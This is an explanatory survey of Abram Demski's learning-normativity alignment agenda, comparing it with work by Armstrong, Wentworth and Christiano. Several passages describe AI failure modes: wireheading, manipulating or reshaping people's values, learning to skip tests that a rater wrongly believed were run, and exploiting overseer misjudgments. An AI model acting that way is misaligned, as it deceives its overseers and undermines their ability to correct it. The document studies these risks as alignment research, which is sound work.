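# Responses to Abram Demski's learning normativity agenda, and how it compares with related alignment proposals

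## What did Demski's agenda ask for?

Learning normativity is a research agenda in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want. Alignment researcher Abram Demski proposed it in November 2020 in *Learning Normativity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. The agenda concerns an AI that must learn how it should behave from people who cannot fully explain this and whose labels, rules and examples may all contain mistakes. Demski set out nine criteria for such a learner and assessed a first design against them, with mixed results, but did not offer a finished method.

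Two older approaches form the background. Value learning means inferring what people want from evidence such as their behaviour, so that an AI can act on it. Imitation learning means training a system to do what people do, as when a language model learns to predict human text. Demski also relies on Goodhart's law: a measure that tracks a goal fairly well tends to stop tracking it once somebody optimises the measure hard. A school that pursues only test scores can raise them while its pupils learn less. In machine learning, the measure is the loss function, the score that training is designed to minimise, and a small error in it can matter a lot when the optimiser is powerful.

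### Correct usage without a rulebook

Demski uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, in the everyday sense of "should". Common practice, rules and approval all indicate what is correct, but none of them defines it. Demski distinguishes learning norms from value learning because norms come out of negotiation between people and so need not maximise any set of values. Imitating people would not achieve correct behaviour, because they often do things that they themselves would call mistakes.

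His main example is language. Speakers make mistakes all the time, so a child has to work out which parts of what she hears are correct usage and which are errors. Speakers also recognise correct usage better than they produce it. Someone who writes a clumsy sentence can usually reread it and fix it, and Demski thinks machine learning could use this ability, because a learner that has it can generate its own corrections. Children are usually fluent before anyone teaches them grammar, and linguists are still trying to work out the rules that native speakers apply without effort. No rulebook or body of text settles what correct English is, and Demski adds that the judgement of its speakers doesn't quite settle it either, but nearly everyone still learns it.

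The example also shows what "better than human" could mean. OpenAI's GPT models of the time learned purely by imitation, so a perfect score at their task would have meant reproducing human typos as often as people make them. A reader could still tell if a model had surpassed the people it learned from, because it would make no spelling mistakes and its arguments would be clearer than theirs.

A gold standard, in statistics, is a proxy that people treat as the truth for some limited purpose. In principle, a learner with the right prior (its probabilities before it sees any evidence) doesn't need one, because it can update on whatever data it gets, however indirect. But someone has to supply the prior. Demski wrote that learning it from people gets "99% of the way there" but falls short because people do not endorse all of their own reactions. He set aside the question of whether 99% would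 be enough for safety.

### The regress

Designers do not know how to specify what an AI should value, and a powerful optimiser would exploit the errors in any specification they wrote. They could have the system learn human values instead, but then they would have to specify what counts as evidence and how behaviour reflects values. A mistake here can lead the system to manipulate people or to seize control of its own reward signal (wireheading). Stuart Armstrong's result that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's values from their errors also applies at this step. The designers could have the system learn how to learn values, but that process needs its own loss function, and they would be no surer of getting that right.

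Each step in this chain is a level. Demski thinks every step back helps, because people can usually give a rough loss function and some useful feedback for the new level, which is better than setting it by guesswork. But no step ends the regress. He proposes learning at all the levels at once by collapsing them into a single learner, so that a lesson from one level carries over to the others. Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, is one lesson that applies at almost every level.

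### Nine criteria under three heads

The first criterion, "no perfect feedback", requires the system to learn even though any one piece of data may be corrupt. "Uncertain feedback" adds that people should be able to say how sure they are. Demski considered two existing techniques for this. With a Jeffrey update, a person directly assigns the resulting probabilities, such as 90% cat and 9% dog for an image, and has to get those figures right. With virtual evidence, the person states only which way the evidence points and how strongly. "Reinterpretable feedback" allows the system to revise its interpretation of feedback as it learns more about the people who gave it.

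An example shows why the last of these is a separate demand. Demski mentions in passing that a system might learn that his feedback is worse right before lunch. Suppose a system gives a 50% probability that an action is acceptable, and a person then labels it "good". This person says "good" of 80% of acceptable actions and 20% of unacceptable ones, so the label is 4:1 evidence that the action is acceptable, and the probability rises to 80%. Later the system discovers that this person's labels before lunch, including this one, are noise, and come out "good" half the time whatever the action. The label is then only 1:1 evidence, so the probability should return to 50%.

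Virtual evidence alone does not let the system correct its estimate after the discovery about lunch, because the system multiplied its odds by four and kept no record connecting that factor to the time of day. Contrary evidence about the action can still lower the estimate, and an equally strong "bad" label would cancel the first one exactly, but the discovery about lunch is not evidence about the action. Treating every label as weaker from the start does not help either, because ten noisy labels at a cautious 2:1 still multiply to 1,024:1.

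A system with reinterpretable feedback stores the label as something a person did, which could have more than one explanation. If *q* is the probability that labels before lunch are noise, the probability that the action is acceptable is 0.8(1 − *q*) + 0.5*q*. That gives 80% when *q* is zero, 65% when *q* is one half, and 50% when the system is sure the labels are noise. At that point, all the other labels from before lunch also stop counting as evidence.

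A standard statistical model can allow for unreliable feedback by adding a variable for reliability. Demski also wants the system to cope with misreadings that nobody listed in advance. For example, people use "weird" to mean sometimes "unusual" and sometimes "bad", and they say they don't understand something when they mean that they don't endorse it. And if "fruit" and "vegetable" turn out not to be useful categories for a system, it should still keep what it learned from labels that used them. The general solution is to learn a mapping from the feedback people give to what they mean by it. A month later, in *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski asked for both "arbitrary reinterpretation" and "robust listening", which means that people can always correct a system that has gone off course. As he noted, the two are in tension, because a system that can reinterpret any feedback could also explain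 away an objection.

If the meaning of feedback is open to revision, training has no fixed loss function to minimise. This leads to the next item, "no perfect loss function", which means that designers should not expect, at any level, to write one function that they would be happy to see optimised. Demski responds to the regress with "learning at all levels" and "between-level sharing". Sharing is necessary because people can comment explicitly on only a few levels, and without it the higher levels would stay almost wholly uncertain.

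The last three criteria concern process-level feedback, which is feedback on how a system reached an answer rather than on the answer itself. Demski claimed that feedback on answers cannot rule out wireheading or manipulation. When a commenter asked whether a result supported this, he said he had looked for a citation and found none, and offered an argument that is plausible but not a proof. A system that models where its reward comes from will predict best if it traces the reward to the physical button. People would rather it traced the reward to what they value, even at some loss of accuracy. Feedback on the reasoning could count against the button model, which feedback on answers favours because it is more accurate.

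"Whole-process feedback" extends this to every adaptive part of the system, including the part that handles feedback. Otherwise designers could have one component produce answers and a second supervise it, with nobody supervising the second. "Learned generalization" requires the system to draw lessons about kinds of hypotheses, since people cannot inspect every hypothesis. Ordinary Bayesian updating does this badly. For example, a system might assign 25% to each of four hypotheses, two of which are dangerous in the same way. If a person rules out one of the dangerous pair, the remaining probabilities are rescaled to add up to 100%, and the other dangerous hypothesis rises to 33%. Demski made the same point about Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible computer program, where deleting a bad program raises the probability of similar ones.

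Demski's trial design, recursive quantilizers, did reasonably well on learning at all levels, but he later judged that it failed on reinterpretable feedback and whole-process feedback.

### Why these nine together

Demski was happier with the list than with his explanation of why it mattered. In March 2021 he published *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, which argues for the whole list in four ways.

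One argument starts from outer alignment, the problem of choosing an objective that would give people what they want if a system pursued it. Value learning represents uncertainty about the objective and reduces it over time. Demski reasons that if the same uncertainty returns one level up, it should be treated the same way there. Another argument concerns recovery from human error. Designers who write a loss function usually mean that good outcomes lie roughly in some direction, but the system receives an exact definition of good. The criteria would let people undo such mistakes wherever they occur, including in the system's architecture.

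Demski was also motivated by inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the intended objective rather than another that arose in training. Engineers can already penalise a neural network for features they dislike, but they have no theory of process-level feedback as rigorous as the theories of other kinds of learning. Finally, Demski wanted to advance learning theory for its own sake. Bayesian theory offers guarantees about how well a learner will come to predict its observations, but no comparable ones about how well it will learn from feedback on its hypotheses.

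The four do not support the whole list equally. Demski said that imperfect feedback and imperfect loss functions matter less if the aim is a theory of process-level feedback. The appeal to learning theory is not an argument about safety.

Demski had called whole-process feedback technically challenging, and a commenter expected the reason to be transparency, the difficulty of seeing what goes on inside a trained model. The commenter said that in human thinking, thoughts about things and thoughts about thoughts are mixed together in one black box. Demski replied that transparency is a real obstacle but that the challenge remains "even if you have magical transparency tools". The system only has to be able to accept feedback on each level of thinking, even if the levels aren't neatly separated.

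Another commenter proposed a system that logs its thoughts, with a component that reads the log, judges it and modifies the system, occasionally including itself. Demski agreed that the problem need not take many years to solve, but he saw a difficulty with recursion. Hypotheses would now make claims about how to evaluate hypotheses, so the system's endorsement of a hypothesis could depend on its endorsement of that same hypothesis. An observation that favours hypothesis A would raise the system's endorsement of A as usual, but it would also lower its endorsement of every hypothesis that A condemns, and this second effect seems to break Bayes' law. He added that each criterion might have an easy answer alone, but that these answers might not combine. His reply identifies a fairly precise difficulty but does not show that the log-keeping design fails.

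### The 2021 review

In June 2021, Jérémy Perret, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman reviewed the agenda as part of an attempt to bring something like peer review to the Alignment Forum. Perret wrote the text and the other two approved it. They found the post thought-provoking and had three main complaints.

The reviewers denied that language has a single correct usage. Newspapers differ over how to treat facts, and what a reader will believe in a story depends on the genre and on the reader. Someone can be better than human at spelling, but compelling writing is not a matter of following more rules of the grammatical kind. On the reviewers' account, a system surpasses people by outranking them at many tasks, each with its own norms, rather than by approaching one ideal. A commenter on the agenda had suggested that rules fail only because language changes, and that the Académie française could write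 good ones if French stopped changing. Demski answered that even if English stopped changing today, people would still be unable to state all its rules and would still make mistakes about them. He also thought that people reflecting on how to settle usage would probably want the language to stay adaptable. His reply addresses change over time but not variety across contexts, so the reviewers' objection to the language example stands. It does less harm to his criteria, because none of them requires a single ideal. A system that learns many local norms from fallible people needs to reinterpret their feedback just as much as one that learns a single norm.

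The reviewers also complained that "feedback" and "process" go undefined. Demski had defined process-level feedback only for a Bayesian learner, as feedback directly on hypotheses. He told one commenter that he was looking for a learning theory of such feedback in any formal framework that allows guarantees, Bayesian or not. Finding a general definition is therefore close to being the goal of the research, which is a fair answer for an agenda but concedes that the definition is missing.

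Perret and colleagues' last complaint was that the post showed that the criteria were useful but did not show that they were critical for safety, so a reader could dismiss them as nice to have. They noted that the March 2021 post did supply arguments on this point. Those arguments link the criteria to recognised dangers, including wireheading and manipulation, but do not establish that a system lacking one of the nine would be unsafe. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought the criteria were stronger than they needed to be.

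### Norms as a target elsewhere

The reviewers pointed out that Shah had already written a post on following human norms. Shah argued that ordinary AI research will keep making systems more capable, while catastrophe comes from a system that does not know what *not* to do. Children learn not to litter or take other people's things, and nobody has to tell a cleaner not to break the vases. Since people manage this without being able to say what their values are, Shah expected norms to be easier to learn than a full account of human values good enough for a very capable AI to optimise. His norms are mainly a society's prohibitions, and following them would keep people in charge while they work out the rest. Demski's normativity is broader because it covers how to think as well as what to avoid, and he wanted the learner to improve its own understanding of the norms.

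*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is closer to Demski in its view of evidence. It argues that AI systems should conform to normative standards suited to their social roles, such as assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. Preferences are then data about the standard, not the target. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's comparisons of its answers. Those people mostly judge how helpful or harmless an answer is, rather than report what they want for themselves. Like Demski, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are dissatisfied with imitation, and they say that without a theory of normative reasoning, fallible human judgement is the only general check on a machine's reasoning. But they would settle the standard by fair agreement. Demski has nothing that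 settles it, since on his view an agreement would be one more piece of evidence.

Many researchers still blur the distinction between evidence and target. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) reports that work in the area often moves between normative concepts and stand-ins such as user preferences without explaining the choice. *Reading the Room* (2026) found that language models show a marked tendency to copy behaviour that no norm calls for, which is roughly what one would expect from Demski's distinction between the common and the correct. It proposes aligning models with the norms that a community shares and enforces. But a community can enforce a norm that its members would reject on reflection. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) instead proposes aligning AI with what people aspire to, arguing that their actual preferences often lead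 societies into dysfunction.

Other recent work examines how values and norms change. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) treats alignment as a social process in which people keep renegotiating their values. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) mathematically model how norms evolve in a population that uses AI heavily, and warn that alignment methods that do not adapt risk locking values in. Adapting also has a risk, because AI systems may shift the norms that people later judge them by. For example, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes a public that accepts more independence from AI agents as it gets used to them. Demski's criteria would let a system revise how it interprets that approval, but they do not specify whether it should treat the shift as a real change in the norm or as corrupted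 feedback. The same paper questions whether a fair procedure for choosing principles would settle such questions, since people would then have to decide what makes a procedure fair.

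## How does it answer Armstrong's and Wentworth's doubts about learning human values?

Demski's regress draws on a result from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), who proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone does not determine a person's preferences. They also argued that Occam's razor does not fix this, because some badly wrong explanations of a person's behaviour are about as simple as possible.

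### Tea, coffee and the missing assumption

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function, which gives the value she places on each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns that reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her rationality and all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, so further observation cannot help.

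Suppose she always picks tea over coffee. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Value of tea | Value of coffee | How she chooses | What a helpful AI would bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is rational and likes tea | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher value | Tea |
| She is perverse and likes coffee | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower value | Coffee |
| She has a fixed habit | 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever the values | Either, or nothing |

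Asking her which drink she prefers does not settle the question, because her answer is also behaviour. Someone who perversely picks the drink she dislikes could also say that she likes it.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every explanation has to reproduce her behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The three in the table are close to this minimum because they add only a few lines of code to the description. Any account of a person also has a perverse version, in which all the values are reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of what it receives. This version produces the same behaviour, and its program is hardly longer. So even if an AI found the right account of someone's values, an account in which she wants the exact reverse would be about equally simple.

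The true account is probably longer than the degenerate ones, though Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a conjecture. The sign reversal does not depend on it. A correct account of a person would have to include the size of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, can change what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and they change their own minds depending on the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could rig a language so that the true account was one character long.

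People do guess each other's preferences and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation, and call these normative assumptions. One such assumption might be that people rarely aim for the opposite of what they want. The remedy is to build such assumptions into the AI.

Armstrong turned this into a research agenda, which he discussed in the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). The AI would do most of the inferring of preferences, but people would supply the assumptions and the method for combining the results. Armstrong looks for preferences inside people's mental models. Someone who avoids an alley for fear of a mugging is comparing two imagined outcomes, and the AI would combine many such comparisons into one utility function,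 which scores how good each outcome is. If someone wants to date a person only because they expect it to make them happy and respected, the AI would record happiness and respect as the preferences, and would steer them away from the date if it wouldn't bring those. Armstrong gave this route at least a 10% chance of leading to safe AI.

In *Learning Normativity*, Demski accepted that the right assumptions would get around the result, but argued that writing them down, or having the AI learn them, leads back into the regress. He also noted Armstrong's view that Bayesian learners can avoid many safety problems if they have the right prior information. Some of that information is about how to think, and Demski argued that there is no known way to give it to a Bayesian learner without a theory of process-level feedback. He described his agenda as groundwork that Armstrong's agenda needs, but allowed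 that Armstrong might disagree. Armstrong does not appear to have replied publicly.

The theorem still applies to Demski's answer. Corrections are behaviour too, so a learner that initially believed people ask for the opposite of what they want would misinterpret every correction, at every level. Demski seems to accept something like this, since he says the system must start in a benign state and make trustworthy generalisations from simple feedback. But the starting assumptions only have to be good enough for feedback to improve them, which is easier than getting them right at the start, though nobody has shown how much easier.

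### Values about things the AI may not recognise

An AI could have the right assumptions about human irrationality and still not know what a person's values refer to. John Wentworth (2020) showed this in *The Pointers Problem* by modelling a person as a perfectly rational agent. She has a causal model of the world with variables *X*, and picks the action *A* that maximises E[*u*(*X*) | do(*A*)], the average of her utility *u* over everything she thinks might happen if she takes that action.

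Most of the variables in *X* are latent, meaning she infers them rather than observing them. Her eyes receive light, and from that she infers trees, cars and other people's happiness. Her utility depends on the true state of these inferred things rather than on her estimate of it, because she wants other people to be happy and not just to look happy to her.

In Wentworth's opening example, an AI shows a person pictures from different possible worlds and asks her to rank the worlds. One world has a genocide in a country that gets little news coverage. She would rank that world low if she knew. But if the killing appears in one picture in a thousand and she sees twenty pictures from each world, she has only about a 2% chance of seeing any sign of it. The AI learns from the few cases in which she did notice, and may conclude that she wants genocides to stay out of the news.

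A natural fix is for the AI to describe its possible actions and have the person rank them. Wentworth replies that she could not work out all the consequences, that her model of the world may be wrong, and that some actions may not fit into it at all. Genetic engineering, for example, would not have fit into a premodern person's model of the world.

Her choices also provide no evidence of how much she values the happiness of people she will never affect, although she may value it a lot. That evidence would be missing even if she were fully rational. Two months later, in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), Demski made a similar point about theorems in decision theory that recover a unique utility function from an agent's choices. Leonard Savage's theorem, for example, requires the agent to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states of the world, including nonsensical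 ones that could never come up.

Wentworth's other main case is a person who values the happiness of ghosts, which do not exist. She wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe they are. An AI that uses her model of the world will make bad predictions, but a better model may not contain the variable she cares about. Wentworth's pointers problem is to find what, if anything, in the world or in another model corresponds to the latent variables in her model. He called it the main conceptual barrier to alignment.

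A commenter objected that a very capable AI would understand what people mean by English words, so it could find the matching variables by listening. This is easier to believe now than in 2020, because language models handle everyday concepts well. Another commenter doubted that the match would be reliable. A person's idea of a fusion generator might include safety features, while the AI's might cover only the most efficient way to do fusion. The AI would also have to act on what it understands. If training rewards it whenever a person presses a button, it may understand exactly what she means when she asks for a generator and still produce a design whose side effects she will notice only after pressing the button.

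### Whose beliefs should the AI use?

Demski replied to Wentworth that an AI should use a person's prior as well as her utility function. Suppose the AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and she does not trust that belief. The AI could know her values perfectly and still make plans that she had good reason to reject. If she does trust the AI's model, an AI that reasons from her prior will trust it too, so on this argument using her prior has no downside.

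The obvious objection is that human beliefs are often bad, and Demski said he had met strong resistance to an earlier version of the idea. He proposed using the prior people would endorse on reflection, which may differ a lot from the one an AI could extract from their behaviour or brains. He thought this also helped with the ghost problem. People have often discovered that something they valued was not part of the real world, and they have views about good and bad ways to respond. He wanted an AI to learn those views instead of having designers impose a general rule for translating between models.

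Wentworth disagreed with the last part. He thought a general method for matching concepts probably exists, if it can return an error when there is no match. It could match "tree", because trees are a repeating pattern that helps any observer, even an alien, make predictions, but it would return an error for "ghost". He expected errors to be fairly rare, but agreed that no rule for handling them was obviously correct and that the best solution would need the philosophical work Demski wanted. So the two disagreed mostly about how many concepts a general method could translate before anyone had to ask what people endorse.

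Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, reviewed Wentworth's post and found its question important but not very new. She thought Wentworth had neglected that people learn, so a person's model of the world is better seen as a prior. She sketched a utility function that would apply to every hypothesis in that prior. She agreed with Demski that the AI should share the prior, but added that the AI could still outperform the person because it would have other ways to observe and act, including access to a computer.

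### Depression as a test case

Demski's January 2021 post used depression as the example instead of ghosts. People talk about depression as one hidden condition that causes symptoms such as low mood and poor sleep. Many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce each other, with no single underlying cause. Suppose people wanted to get rid of depression but could not understand the second view, and an AI had only the second view. The AI would know more about the problem than they did, but it would have no variable called "depression" to reduce.

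The AI should not try to convince people that depression has gone. Nor should it adopt the cruder human model, because it would then treat depression less well. Wentworth's approach was to find the most faithful translation. Demski thought this was close, but he wanted the AI to fail gracefully when no translation was good, and he saw no reason why the people being helped would want the closest translation for its own sake.

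Demski considered the case from people's point of view. They can watch the AI, inspect its design and form beliefs about how well it tracks depression. They can even believe that it tracks depression better than they do, as a patient might trust a psychiatrist who won a Nobel prize for a new theory of the illness. Demski therefore proposed that an AI should pursue people's values using models that, in those people's own judgment, track what they care about.

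The AI should aim for an estimate that people expect to correlate with the true level of depression, rather than one that matches their own estimate. If a patient hides her symptoms from her family, the family's estimate is too low, and an AI that aimed to agree with the family would learn to report that she is fine. A commenter who had reached a similar view thought that any solution would have to use this approach at some level. It depends on people judging well whether a model is trustworthy, and an AI might win their trust without deserving it. Demski acknowledged that the standard is subjective. If hidden variables may not exist, people have to decide what would count as tracking them better, and he regarded that decision as part of normativity.

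Demski also reworked the ghost example. Suppose people justify honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives by saying that these please their ancestors' ghosts, and then learn that there are no ghosts. They could keep the values and drop the explanation, or they could drop every value they had justified by ghosts and keep only pleasures such as dancing. They might not trust their own first reaction, so an AI should not assume that it shows their true values. One commenter thought the example was more elaborate than necessary. People who burn incense for ghosts may do it for the ghosts' sake, to conform, or because they like incense. This is the same ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described, and it arises even without a collapse in anyone's morality.

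Even with a good translation, the AI might change people's values to make them easier to satisfy. Demski considered a proposal, which he tentatively attributed to Armstrong, that the AI should plan as if its manipulation had no effect. He was not sure how the AI would identify manipulation. In his example of how such planning could go wrong, Ben and Sally are in the same room, hear the same messages and are equally easy to influence. If the AI has to treat only Sally as immune, it will wrongly plan for the two to react differently. Demski preferred process-level feedback, which could teach the AI that manipulation rests on a misunderstanding of the goal.

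### Treating instructions as messages

Wentworth raised a different idea for handling imperfect feedback in a comment on Demski's agenda, then developed it in *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* (2020). A communication prior is the assumption that someone chose their words in order to be understood. In his example, Alice has a red triangle, a blue square or a red circle, and she can send Bob only one of three messages: "My object is round", "My object is red" or "This is not a pipe".

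If Bob takes the messages literally, "red" gives the triangle and the circle a 50% chance each, and "not a pipe" gives him no information. But if Alice had the circle, she would have said "round", so "red" must mean the triangle. And since she had a clear message for each of the red objects, "not a pipe" must mean the blue square. An AI could interpret its instructions, its training data and even its own source code in the same way. If the code contained a small mistake, the AI could recognise that its designers had meant something else. Wentworth hoped that any system that started close enough would correct itself from there.

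Demski thought something like this was needed, and said it began to address reinterpretable feedback, where his own design had failed. But he objected that it builds in one model of communication that the system might never outgrow. He would rather specify what it means to learn at every level and then teach the system about communication like anything else. Wentworth largely agreed. The strategy depended on the AI outgrowing its first model of communication, and he said essentially no theory showed that it would.

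Suppose that, in the game, Alice has the circle and says "red" without thinking it through. A literal-minded Bob still gives the circle a 50% chance, whereas the cleverer Bob has ruled it out. A commenter on Wentworth's post cited research on how AI systems interpret human teaching, in which the literal assumption was also more robust. Wentworth conceded that a system in which everything is open to revision has nothing fixed to fall back on if it starts in the wrong place, which is also a problem for Demski. He added that his proposal left the pointers problem unsolved.

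### Later work on translation

Armstrong moved towards the same problem. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of an AI safety research podcast, he discussed how an AI could extend its concepts sensibly when circumstances change. For example, it might have to decide what "mass" means after learning about relativity, or whether a new combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog.

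Others looked at what happens when an AI has too simple a model of people. Charlie Steiner's *New year, new research agenda post* (2022) warns that an AI will manipulate people if it assumes they can't be manipulated, because they will seem to love the results. Calling something manipulation means rejecting some of the preferences that one's behaviour reveals, so Steiner expected that avoiding manipulation would require sophisticated value learning.

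The same problem arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people rate what they believe an AI did. If a programmer approves code because she wrongly thinks the AI tested it, her approval is evidence that she values testing. A system that took the approval at face value would learn that it can skip the tests. Researchers have since studied when a model of the evaluator's beliefs would let a system recover what she values, and when her feedback would still fit several possible values. Using such a model is a concrete case of reinterpreting feedback, although it handles only the misreadings that the model covers.

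*Value learning in the absence of ground truth* (2024) discusses Demski's work directly and cites it as one of its inspirations. It argues that there is no fixed set of human values to learn, and compares three models of how an AI could still choose well. One, by Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms, treats some choices as conventions. If Alice says that a cookie gives her 1 unit of happiness and Bob says 3.5, their units may differ, so there may be no fact about who should have it. Another, by Richard Pettigrew, weighs the preferences of a person's past and future selves. Judging the designs only on paper, the post finds the third, Demski's recursive quantilizers, the most promising because they allow values both to improve and to stay open to change. The claim that each round of selection improves on the last assumes that the early judges are sound, and Demski had already warned that malicious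 judges could plant subtle bugs in later rounds and then disappear.

Wentworth came to describe people as uncertain about their own values. Wentworth and David Lorell's *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024) argues that each person has a mental map of what they value and updates it on evidence, such as being disappointed after getting what they wanted. This is close to Demski's view that no report of what people want should be final.

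Wentworth and Lorell have also used what they call natural latents to work out when one agent's concepts must translate into another's. For example, suppose a coin with an unknown bias is flipped in two long runs. Either run is enough to estimate the bias closely, and once the bias is known, neither run helps predict the other. They proved that if two agents make the same predictions about the flips, and the second agent's hidden variables fully account for the connection between the runs, then those variables must contain the bias in some form. Approximate versions of the result also hold. The result gives a mathematical basis to Wentworth's hope for a general correspondence.

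But the theorem assumes that the agents agree in their predictions, while the pointers problem is worst when the AI predicts much better than people do. Depression may also fail the condition. If poor sleep worsens mood and low mood worsens sleep, there may be no single hidden variable that explains their connection. In that case, the theorem wouldn't guarantee a translation, and the AI would need something like Demski's test of whether people trust its model to track what they care about.

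## How does it differ from Christiano's amplification and approval-directed agents?

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had spent several years on designs that, like Demski's agenda, leave the hard questions about values to a process of human deliberation. Christiano and Demski differ over how much of that process should stay open to correction.

### Approval-directed agents

In *Approval directed agents*, on the explainer site Arbital, Christiano described an AI called Arthur and a person called Hugh who oversees it. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if better ones exist, whereas a goal-directed agent would play whatever moves were most likely to win.

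Arthur's decisions are therefore only as good as Hugh's judgment. But because Hugh rarely has to rate anything in practice, Arthur can predict what he would say after hours of thought, with assistants and powerful computers. Hugh could also rate tiny steps, such as which chess positions to examine next. Christiano thought a system built from billions of such steps could be much smarter than Hugh.

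Hugh might rate some actions highly because he misunderstands them, and Arthur would find those actions if it searched for high ratings. Christiano proposed that Arthur also choose its internal steps by Hugh's approval. Hugh would not approve of a search for his own mistakes, so Arthur would not carry one out. This is close to what Demski later called process-level feedback.

Arthur's choices depend heavily on how Hugh rates actions. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead gives waiting 0.995 when the bridge is safe, because a short delay does little harm, Arthur waits. Christiano's solution was for Hugh to rate more carefully. Demski would also want Arthur to be able to learn that Hugh's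 ratings leave out the size of the risk.

Christiano later grouped this design with others that serve what users want in the short term, and called them act-based agents. In *Act based agents*, also on Arbital, he argued that they tolerate errors well. Even a system with a very crude understanding of people could tell that its user would not approve of murder. A roughly correct understanding would lead the system to ask the user what to do and to avoid manipulation, which would eventually correct the remaining errors. But such agents have only as much foresight as their users. Christiano thought users could keep up if, with AI help, they could evaluate a decision the AI made in seconds within, say, a few days.

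Demski wanted systems to treat "good" and "bad" labels much as Christiano's agent, Arthur, treats ratings from its overseer, Hugh. But in *Learning Normativity* he refused to make approval a gold standard. Perret and colleagues described approval as a single level of feedback, whereas Demski also wanted feedback about approval. This contrast is a little unfair to Christiano, because Arthur can change its own reasoning, and even its overseer, if Hugh approves. But in Christiano's design, Hugh's considered rating is the right answer by definition. Christiano saw a risk that very long reflection might change Hugh's priorities or convince him that he lives in a simulation, so he preferred to ask what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk. Demski would treat even that answer as evidence, which the system may have reason to discount.

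### HCH and iterated amplification

Christiano's most precise definition of considered judgment is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a person named Hugh answers questions with the help of a machine that answers exactly as he would if he had the same machine. In effect, he can consult copies of himself, who can consult further copies. If someone asks whether a town should build a hospital, Hugh could ask one copy about the cost and another about local health, and each could divide its question again. Christiano said HCH had plenty of problems, but he knew of no better way to specify a person's enlightened judgment.

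A commenter pointed out that the definition may have many solutions, some of them strange. For example, if every copy repeats what the next copy tells him, any answer fits the definition. Demski had the same worry about an infinite HCH. He noted that designers can avoid the problem by giving each question a limited budget for further questions, or by stopping the process at random.

Nobody can build HCH, so iterated amplification approximates it. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* describes the loop in simplified form. A person *H* works with many copies of a simple agent A[0]. Developers then train a faster agent, A[1], to do what the whole team did. The person goes on to work with copies of A[1], and so on:

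A[*n*+1] = Distil(Amplify(*H*, A[*n*]))

Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* compares iterated amplification to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that improved by learning to predict the results of its own searches. The hope is that the agent stays aligned with its user as it becomes more capable. The first experiments, described in OpenAI's *Amplifying AI training*, used an algorithm in place of the person, so they don't show how well the process preserves human judgment.

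Christiano's plan also includes some scrutiny of reasoning. According to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, developers would train the agent to explain its actions in as much detail as anyone requests. They would thoroughly check a random selection of explanations and severely punish any that seemed subversive. Demski's process-level feedback goes further because people can also inspect a system's code and the steps it carries out, so they don't have to rely on its explanations.

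A person with helpers may still learn less from a huge dataset than a neural network does. Four months before Demski's agenda, Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, proposed a way round this. Suppose an AI has billions of past forecasting questions with their answers and must answer new ones. A neural network would generalise in ways that depend on quirks of its training. A person would generalise more sensibly but could not read all the data. Christiano's method therefore searches for background notes, *Z*, that would help a person answer. People judge how plausible the notes are, and how likely each past answer *y* to a question *x* would be if the notes were true. A model learns to imitate these judgments, so that people don't have to make billions of them. The best notes maximise

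log Prior(*Z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *Z*)

For example, suppose people give one set of notes a prior probability of 10% and another 1%. They assign 60% to each correct answer when using the first set and 80% when using the second. After five questions, the first set is ahead, because 0.1 × 0.6⁵ is about 0.008 and 0.01 × 0.8⁵ is about 0.003. After ten questions, the second set is ahead, by about 0.0011 to 0.0006.

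To go beyond human level, *Z* could be a whole library, and two AI systems could debate what it implies by citing short passages to a human judge. In later comments, Christiano was less optimistic about compressing so much information and instead considered the case where people have time to study *Z* even if it is as large as the neural network.

### Two versions of recursive quantilizers

Demski built his own design from quantilizers. *AI risk intro 2* credits these to Jessica Taylor and describes them as a mixture of maximising a goal and imitating people. A quantilizer starts with a trusted set of options, ranks them with a value function, and picks at random from the top fraction. Given 1,000 cost-cutting plans like those factory managers write, it might pick at random from the top 50. The top-ranked plan might exploit a flaw in the value function, but the quantilizer is unlikely to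 choose it.

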